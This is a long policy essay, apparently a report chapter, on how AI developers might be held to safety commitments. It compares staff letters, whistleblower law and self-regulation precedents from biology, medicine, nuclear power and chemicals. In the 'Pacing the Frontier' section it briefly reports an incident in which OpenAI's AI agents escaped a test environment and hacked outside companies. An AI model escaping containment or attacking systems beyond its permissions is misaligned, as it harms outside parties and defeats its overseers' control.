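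Among the six companies the Stanford index covered every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last, according to Stanford University (2025). AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. These shifts reflect real changes in disclosure. Meta, for instance, published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model. AI21 may have responded to its poor score, though nobody has shown that it did. Two of the best-known developers let their good scores fall, so the embarrassment can't have hurt them much.

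Campaigners have an easier case when a company has already made a promise. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety testing. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that more safety information was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't published the card. British lawmakers later questioned the delay because Google had made public commitments about such documents. Google eventually published the documents, but it had said from the start that it would, so the criticism may only have sped up their publication.

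### Staff who can leave or refuse

Employees can withhold their work, which gives them more power than outside critics. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google then said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. This is probably the clearest case of staff changing an AI company's conduct, although Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

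Staff don't always use this power to push for more oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. When employees resign over safety, the company also loses the people most likely to object.

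A threat to leave is also weaker if a rival will do the work instead. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees addressed this problem by signing a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged both companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. Signing a letter is a much weaker step than refusing the work, but if staff at every likely supplier did refuse, no company would lose a contract to a less scrupulous rival.

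### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest such letter of 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They were particularly concerned about automated development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones.

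It is hard to treat the letter as pressure by staff on management, because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic had taken a similar position before the letter appeared, calling for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies.

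OpenAI responded to the letter with a statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said it believed the world would need to pace AI development at some point, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools. It announced no change to its own practice. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, and in November Amodei outlined legislation.

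The letter may have made these statements easier, since a chief executive risks less by saying what more than a thousand people in the industry have already signed. The July incident could have had the same effect without the letter. The letter did show that many people at competing companies would sign the same request, which is useful to a government that wants to know whether the industry would resist.

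### Objecting from inside

Employees can also object to a decision before the company carries it out. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, examined three disasters and found that in each, people had raised concerns through the proper channels and their superiors had overruled them through proper procedures. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers at the company that made its rocket boosters warned that the cold could make the seals fail. The launch went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, managers at the US aviation regulator overruled their own engineers' concerns about certifying the aircraft.

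The paper proposes giving objections formal standing. Staff would document their objections, someone would have to answer in writing, and staff could take the matter to a person outside the management chain responsible for the schedule. The cases can't show how often internal dissent works, because the paper covers well-documented disasters, and when an objection prevents an accident, there is no comparable event to investigate.

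OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised the question of what staff can safely say, and to whom. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI said it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail about what the researchers had done.

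The researchers disagreed. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

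The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality policy while doing safety work in good faith. The three also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had chilled the company's culture of open disagreement on safety. No one has surveyed the remaining staff to test this. Such an effect is plausible even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe.

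### Protection for whistleblowers

Fear of dismissal can change whether a company complies, even if few employees would ever report a breach. In the earlier example, a company gains by cheating when p is below 0.25. Suppose 20 employees know about a breach, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so the company does better to comply. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18%, and the company gains by cheating. It could lower the chance by about as much by letting only ten people know. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why legal protection and access to information both matter.

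Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but a reckless experiment may be legal. In a June 2024 open letter, former OpenAI employees called this protection inadequate and accused AI companies of retaliating against people who spoke out, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. The Act also protects covered employees who report violations of it, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting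 channel.

The protection is narrow in two ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something may not be covered. It also applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. That list doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists, so a conversation with METR would not by itself count as a protected report under these provisions.

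In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill to protect people who report AI dangers as well as violations of law. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so an employee worried about an internal experiment may have no breach to report.

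## How did biology and medicine get their rules for research followed?

Biologists and doctors have worked for decades under research rules that apply before there is a product to sell. Some of these rules began as requests from one group of scientists to another, without legal force, so they are the closest precedents for a safety standard on AI research. Researchers mostly followed them when the people insisting on them also controlled something the researchers needed, such as grant money, publication or a licence to practise.

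### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biologist Paul Berg, told people on a summer course about a plan to join DNA from a monkey virus to a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, an instructor on the course, feared that the bacteria might spread harmful genes and phoned Berg to argue against the experiment. Berg and Mertz dropped it, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission.

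Two years later gene splicing had become much more practical, and a phone call to one laboratory was no longer enough. In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says scientists universally observed it, and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation either.

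That is a remarkable record for a rule with no penalty, but the pause lasted only about seven months, and everyone expected proper rules to replace it. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to racing drivers holding position for a few laps under a caution flag, which is much easier to ask of them than a permanent limit on their engines.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow. Some notable participants objected, according to the Nobel Prize website, but the conference concluded that the research should continue under strict guidelines. On the day it ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded work, which gave the scientists' agreement an enforcer. NIH issued full guidelines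 in June 1976.

The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. Some containment was physical, such as a better-sealed laboratory, and some was biological, such as weakened bacteria. A biosafety committee at the researcher's own institution had to approve most experiments in advance, and the lead scientist had to report safety problems. According to the Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982), the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research that was funded by NIH or sponsored by an institution that received NIH support. A scientist at a university with NIH support therefore couldn't avoid them by finding private money for one experiment. The National Science Foundation made the same guidelines a condition of its grants, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General (2021).

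### Three alleged breaches

Cook-Deegan describes two known violations of the guidelines and one false alarm. The earlier violation was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where several teams were racing rivals to copy the gene for insulin. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher, heard the news by phone and started work, apparently unaware that the NIH director still had to certify the plasmid. He learned of this requirement in early February, and in early March he confirmed that he had copied the rat insulin gene. He then destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

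UCSF announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, while Congress was debating whether scientists could regulate themselves. A reporter for *Science* revealed the breach in September. Senate hearings followed, but NIH took no further action, and the plasmid turned out to be safe. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case cast doubt on how complete the original investigations had been. Part of the trouble was that the NIH committee met quarterly while the rival laboratories competed day by day.

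The false alarm concerned Charles Thomas at Harvard, an outspoken critic of the guidelines. An environmental group used a freedom of information request to discover that NIH had no signed safety agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators eventually found that he had followed the rules and that the paperwork had gone missing. In the meantime, the unproven allegation was enough to put his grants for recombinant DNA work on hold for five months.

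Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. In May 1979 he asked a UCLA committee for permission to treat patients with inherited blood disorders by inserting genes into their cells. The review took 14 months, partly because two committees each waited for the other. In July 1980 Cline went abroad and treated a young woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He used recombinant DNA after telling both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. UCLA's committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished treating the second patient.

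Rumours spread among blood researchers and reached two people at NIH. One of them, the bioethicist John Fletcher, phoned Cline, who denied the rumours. NIH wrote to UCLA in September asking for the facts, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October.

Cline resigned as head of his department. NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding from one grant and put conditions on the others. The grant it stopped was for experiments on mice, and Cline's application had proposed neither human experiments nor recombinant DNA. The Grant Appeals Board still upheld the penalty and did not accept the lack of harm to the patients as an excuse. He had paid for the work abroad partly with non-federal money, but NIH could still punish him because his other research depended on its funding. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to new applications. Cook-Deegan thinks the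 damage to his reputation hurt more than the lost money, which would make it a fitting penalty if he had wanted fame.

NIH had strong power over researchers because it funded them. But the committee system only delayed Cline's experiments, and NIH learned about them only after he had done them.

### Firms that took no federal money

The guidelines did not bind a company that paid for its own research and did it outside a university. To close this gap, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research over several years. In *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, a government lawyer described to university patent officials an administration bill that would have required projects to be registered before they began, whoever paid for them. None of the bills became law.

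Several local governments imposed their own restrictions on recombinant DNA research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, imposed a moratorium and lifted it in early 1977 after a bitter debate. The city then passed an ordinance that applied the NIH guidelines, with some additions, to everyone doing this research there, including companies.

Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers elsewhere followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. This is encouraging for those who hope AI companies will do the same, though no inspections of private laboratories would have revealed quiet violations. The firms also had good reasons to comply, since researchers understood that the field could lose public support after a scandal, and Congress might have passed something much stricter. The guidelines also became less burdensome. NIH amended them five times between 1978 and 1980,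 and the feared hazards looked increasingly speculative as evidence accumulated. Cook-Deegan suspects that more people would have broken the rules if they had been more burdensome or less flexible.

For most of the two decades after the mid-1970s, the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), so it had no funding to withdraw if researchers broke rules. The research continued at private centres, which paid for it with patients' fees and donations. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the research by refusing to fund it.

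### Medical journals and unregistered trials

Journal editors had a different kind of power over researchers. A company that runs ten trials of a drug can publish only the three that went well. Doctors can detect this only if a public list shows which trials began. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website, had accepted registrations since 2000. A US law already required sponsors to register some trials of treatments for serious conditions, but it did not cover many other trials.

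In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its members would not publish unregistered trials. From July 2005, researchers starting a new trial had to register it before enrolling the first patient, and those with trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them. In *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), the editors recalled "much angst" among researchers and sponsors, who feared that registration would be a burden and stifle competition.

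The effect was quick. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the register before and after the September deadline.

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| **All registered studies** | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| **Trials of treatments, from industry** | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| **Trials of treatments, from universities, foundations and others** | 273 | 4,825 |
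| **Organisations registering studies** | 667 | 1,969 |

Registrations rose by 73% in under five months, with a sharp peak around the deadline. There is no comparison group, but that peak would be hard to explain without the editors' rule. Commercial sponsors also registered 1,348 studies of a kind that the US law didn't cover, up from 77. The editors had leverage because researchers and drug companies both wanted to publish in their journals. Several leading journals also acted together, so an author couldn't simply take an unregistered trial from one to another.

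Many of the registry entries were incomplete or vague. Sponsors could leave out the main outcome they planned to measure, and 24% of the new industry trials did, although recording it would stop sponsors from changing it later. Before the deadline, 91% of Merck's drug and vaccine trials had a vague entry in place of the treatment's name, but by October fewer than 1% did. Zarin and colleagues concluded that registering a trial was little evidence that its sponsor was following the policy properly.

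Two decades later, late registration is still common. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without registering them properly in advance. Most had been registered late, typically by about six months, and 23 had never been registered. Other journals, or occasionally *The BMJ* itself, later published 155 of the 176, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule.

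Only about a sixth of the published papers disclosed the late registration. When *The BMJ* had asked authors of late-registered trials whether they had registered in advance, 72 answered, and 60 of them wrongly said yes. The sample includes only trials that an editor had already flagged, so it doesn't measure how common late registration is overall. It does show that a rejected author can usually find another journal, after a median delay of a year from the first submission.

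The odds that a trial lacked proper advance registration were about 80% lower for trials with non-profit funding than for trials with no funding or no funding information. Better-run trials may attract more funding, but funders can also require registration before the work starts, whereas editors see the paper after the work is finished.

### Unreported results

Results can go unreported even when a trial is registered. US law requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion, and lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fine those who don't. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were very likely required to post them. In March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials.

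The FDA has rarely gone beyond preliminary warnings over missing trial data. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. By mid-2026, the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed no fines against the eight recipients. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reported two more letters in October.

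In the earlier calculation, a member cheats when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss is smaller than the cost of complying. A missing result is easy to detect because the register is public and the deadline is known, but the expected loss is small because the FDA almost never imposes a fine. Yet around 70% of the studies have results on the register, so most sponsors comply for some other reason, such as respect for the law, pressure from their universities or the risk of an eventual fine.

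*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* suggests that legal and NIH mandates increase reporting even without fines. It found that 46% of 1,091 trials had posted summary results on the register, compared with 77% in earlier research on trials that the law or an NIH policy covered. The two groups of trials may differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be credited to the mandates.

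### He Jiankui and the people who knew

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and he tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to infect cells. The girls could pass the changes on to their children. The medical case was weak because his team was already washing the virus from the fathers' sperm. Neither girl ended up with the intended mutation.

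Scientists almost universally opposed using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but the written rules were weaker. Chinese guidelines from 2003 ruled it out but had no legal force (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *Making sense of it all*). In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, and the committee relied partly on voluntary self-regulation by the profession.

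About sixty people outside He Jiankui's project knew or suspected what was happening before it became public, according to a list kept by his publicist. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes how several of them reacted. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, responded critically to news of the pregnancy and wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Stephen Quake of Stanford, a former supervisor of He Jiankui, discouraged the experiment and then urged him to get the proper ethical approvals. Yu Jun, a Chinese geneticist, was in the room while two couples discussed the consent forms, and later said it was none of his business. At least one Chinese politician also knew.

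Matthew Porteus, another Stanford scientist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment*, 2018) that he had been angry and had urged He Jiankui to talk to senior Chinese colleagues. By then He Jiankui was saying a hospital ethics board had approved the work. Chinese investigators later concluded that he had forged the ethics documents, though Cohen notes they published no proof.

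The objectors therefore took their concerns to He Jiankui, who had already decided to go ahead, and it wasn't obvious where else they could take them. David Baltimore, who co-chaired the summit where He Jiankui presented the work, said that "we had no authority to stop him", according to *Governing with public engagement*. Scientists had no clear duty to report a colleague in another country, and no international body existed to receive the report. Stanford later reviewed the conduct of Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist William Hurlbut, and found that they had taken no part in the research and had expressed serious concerns to He Jiankui, according to Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement*.

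This case complicates the earlier whistleblower example, which assumed that each person who knew of a breach had an independent 2% chance of reporting it. With sixty people, the chance of at least one report would be about 70%. But the sixty people's decisions were not independent, because they all faced the same uncertainty about whom to tell. In Cline's case a rumour was enough because it reached people at NIH, which could demand an answer from a university that needed NIH funding.

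A journalist exposed the experiment after finding it described in China's official register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had registered it only on 8 November, after the twins were born. Cohen doesn't explain why, but He Jiankui was preparing a paper, and leading journals would have expected the trial to be registered. The editors' rule may have helped to expose him, even though he followed it far too late.

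The university dismissed He Jiankui. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and it gave two collaborators lighter sentences. Since China had no specific binding law on editing embryos, the court convicted them of practising medicine without the necessary qualifications. The punishment was far heavier than Cline's, and it rested on the state's control over who may treat patients. That control applied only within China. In 2017 He Jiankui had asked a business contact about investors for a gene-editing company in China or in Thailand, where regulators might be friendlier.

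### Companies that make DNA to order

Laboratories can buy custom DNA from suppliers, and someone might use this service to obtain part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and to check that the customer is legitimate. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world market.

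This is a voluntary club of the kind that Potoski and Prakash describe, but screening takes suppliers time and money and gives honest customers nothing extra, while dishonest ones can go to the suppliers that make up the other 20%. The members' own checks have also proved unreliable. In 2023 researchers at MIT placed disguised test orders with 38 suppliers, including consortium members, and nearly all of them sent the material.

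Governments have mostly acted through the buyers. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to let agencies cut off funding for violations, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. Like the method NIH adopted in 1976, the American approach depends on the threat of losing federal funding, so it doesn't reach private buyers who receive none. The 2025 order called for a plan to address this gap for dangerous biological research in general.

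### Would the same methods work on an AI developer?

Each of these rules depends on something that researchers need, and each leaves some of them a way to do without it.

| Rule | What the enforcer controls | How someone can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| **NIH guidelines** | Grants to the researcher and the institution | Work at a privately funded company |
| **Trial registration** | Publication in leading journals | Send the paper to a journal that doesn't check |
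| **China's bar on implanting edited embryos** | The right to practise medicine, backed by prison | Move to a country with looser rules |
| **DNA order screening** | The supply of custom DNA | Find a supplier that doesn't screen |

A frontier AI developer starts out in the position described in the right-hand column. Its money comes from investors and customers, so no research funder can withdraw a grant. It can choose not to publish its results, which is why the impact statements at NeurIPS had little influence on companies. American developers also don't need a licence to train a model. In these respects, AI research in private companies looks more like IVF research in the 1980s than like university biology.

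Secrecy also makes violations harder to detect. Ullrich, Cline and He Jiankui all wanted scientific credit, which they could get only by telling people about their results, and that gave reporters and colleagues something to find. An AI company can profit from a discovery by using it in its next model, without announcing how it made the discovery.

The best counterexample is the private biology companies that followed the NIH guidelines even though nobody could take away their funding. Their compliance suggests that fear of a stricter law and concern for the field's reputation can sometimes replace an enforcer. AI companies share both worries. But the biologists' rules became easier to follow within a few years because the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared, whereas AI companies would have to keep following if-then commitments that require more expensive safeguards as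 models become more capable.

Governments could still borrow NIH's practice of tying money to the conduct of a whole institution. For example, NIH punished Cline's unapproved work on patients by stopping a grant for experiments on mice. A government contract that covered all of an AI supplier's research would work similarly, but only on developers that value government business more than the freedom to skip the precaution.

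## What happened when nuclear, chemical and manufacturing firms regulated themselves?

Many nuclear, chemical and manufacturing companies have accepted rules that go beyond the law, even though they don't depend on research grants or journals. In the American nuclear industry, staff from other companies help inspect and grade each plant. Chemical companies at first assessed themselves. Manufacturers that adopt ISO 14001 usually pay private auditors to certify them. The different results of these programmes give some idea of what a similar programme for frontier AI would need.

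### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened every company that owned a reactor, because a frightened public could turn against all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the government regulator, argues that plant owners realized only after Three Mile Island that they were in effect each other's insurers.

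Before the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants pay for themselves. No law required it. Its main work is a repeating cycle:

1. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at a plant. INPO's own staff and experienced people on loan from other companies watch the operators and maintenance crews at work.
2. The team reports the problems it found to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, who have to respond with a plan. INPO also grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the grade confidential.
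3. At a private annual conference, INPO shows the assembled chief executives how each plant scored, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.
4. The industry's mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. Leaving INPO is hardly an option, since Devanney says a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.
5. If a company still doesn't act, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close the plant. By 2000 INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown, according to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

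INPO offers help as well as criticism. Its *Member services* page describes experienced team leads who bring in experts to fix a plant's weaknesses. A chief executive therefore has some reason to be open with the inspectors, who may know how another plant solved the same problem.

### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of this system came at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. Two large reactors had run there since July 1974, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but its operator, Philadelphia Electric, was slow to change. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

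INPO thought the company's recovery plans did too little about senior management. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that the conduct at Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the country. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early. Neither reactor ran again until 1989.

Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for the owners' situation, in which one careless company could ruin the rest. Rees considered INPO highly successful. He wrote that chief executives cared a great deal about how they looked to their peers, and that many people in the industry had absorbed the strict habits of the nuclear navy. King and Lenox point to other conditions that Rees identified. The industry had few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent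 more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. INPO could also turn to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Peach Bottom supports Rees's point about the regulator more clearly than the one about peer pressure. Years of private criticism had not fixed the plant. INPO's letter succeeded when the reactors were closed and losing money, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. The NRC and INPO still work closely together. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, David Wright, joined INPO's Jeff Place for a public conversation at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025.

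### The price of secrecy

INPO keeps its reports and grades from the public on the theory that plant workers speak more freely when their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. People who live near a plant therefore can't find out if it has a poor grade. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the NRC to release INPO reports in its possession. The dispute lasted until 1992, when a federal appeals court let the NRC keep the reports secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

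Secrecy is more worrying when the inspected companies also control the inspector. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an INPO board of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member companies, elected by the members. This would be a serious weakness in most industries, but each director's company could have to help pay for an accident at another company's nuclear plant. The directors therefore have a financial reason to want strict inspections, at least of other companies' plants.

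It is hard to measure how much safer INPO has made nuclear plants. Every American company that operates a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and serious accidents are too rare to serve as a measure. Other things changed too. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits two decades of better performance to several causes, including INPO, the companies' own safety culture and a strong independent regulator.

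### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

The chemical industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes covered over 100 management practices. They identified areas for companies to work on but set no required results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. AI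 developers have similar freedom in their frontier safety frameworks.

Nobody outside a company had to check what it did. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

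### What King and Lenox measured

King and Lenox asked whether a programme like Responsible Care could work through embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good ideas, or whether companies would join for the reputation and do little. They studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990 and about 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

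The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their emissions. King and Lenox added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was, based on the government's thresholds for reporting accidental spills. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound threshold, such as isopropyl alcohol.

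They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would emit in a given year, and scored each plant on the difference between its actual emissions and the estimate. For example, a plant that emits 90 units when the estimate is 100 is 10 below. If it emits 80 the next year, but the estimate has fallen to 85 because similar plants have improved faster, it is only 5 below. Its relative performance has worsened even though it pollutes less. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

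Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they polluted more than expected for their size and type, were in a dirtier part of the industry, or had a well-known name. King and Lenox measured how well known the names were by asking business students which ones they recognised. The dirtier companies had the most to gain from a good collective reputation. Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which a club attracts the firms it least wants because it can't tell them apart or doesn't turn them away.

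From 1990, members improved their relative performance more slowly than comparable non-members. This is the study's most quoted result, but it is less certain than the finding about who joined. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies that their other data might have missed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make their relative performance look worse than it was. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement and may have slowed it.

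The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. Progress sped up after Responsible Care began, but only among non-members, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's public benefit, though it is still a fair way to measure how little the programme changed its members.

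The codes covered more than emissions. In an earlier study of 16 mid-sized members, which Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice*, some said the programme had little effect on their activities, while others called it a new way of thinking. All 16 had begun auditing the safety of the companies that transported their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. This suggests that members found it easier to be strict with their business partners than with themselves, though the study was small, relied on interviews and had no comparison group.

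### What changed when members could lose their place

The trade association gradually strengthened its oversight. From 1996 it gave the names of slow members to a committee of its board, and some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on some parts of the programme and show the ranking to all of them, which resembles INPO's method of embarrassing a chief executive in front of peers. Outside reviews had been available since 1994, but only about half of the members had chosen to have one by July 2000. Reviewers checked that a company had, for instance, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work.

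Chemical distributors, which buy from the manufacturers and deliver to smaller customers, went much further. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing. By April 2000 the auditors had visited more than 120 distributors and told three of them to fix their management systems and pay for another audit.

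Distributors accepted this because manufacturers in Responsible Care had to check them anyway, and one shared audit was less trouble than a different one from each manufacturer. A distributor that refused could lose its suppliers as well as its membership. A group of 18 manufacturers also paid for a stricter inspection of how distributors actually handled dangerous chemicals, such as when unloading a truck. Nash concludes that industry codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

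The expulsions show that a trade association can expel members that refuse an audit, but when Nash wrote, nobody had measured whether the audits reduced pollution or accidents. The association also kept the names of expelled companies secret, so the public couldn't tell them from companies that had never joined.

Responsible Care later adopted tougher rules. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research in October 2002 by saying it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The association then required outside certification of members' management systems. In the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Basta called the change to mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable for a programme that may have started as a way to head off regulation.

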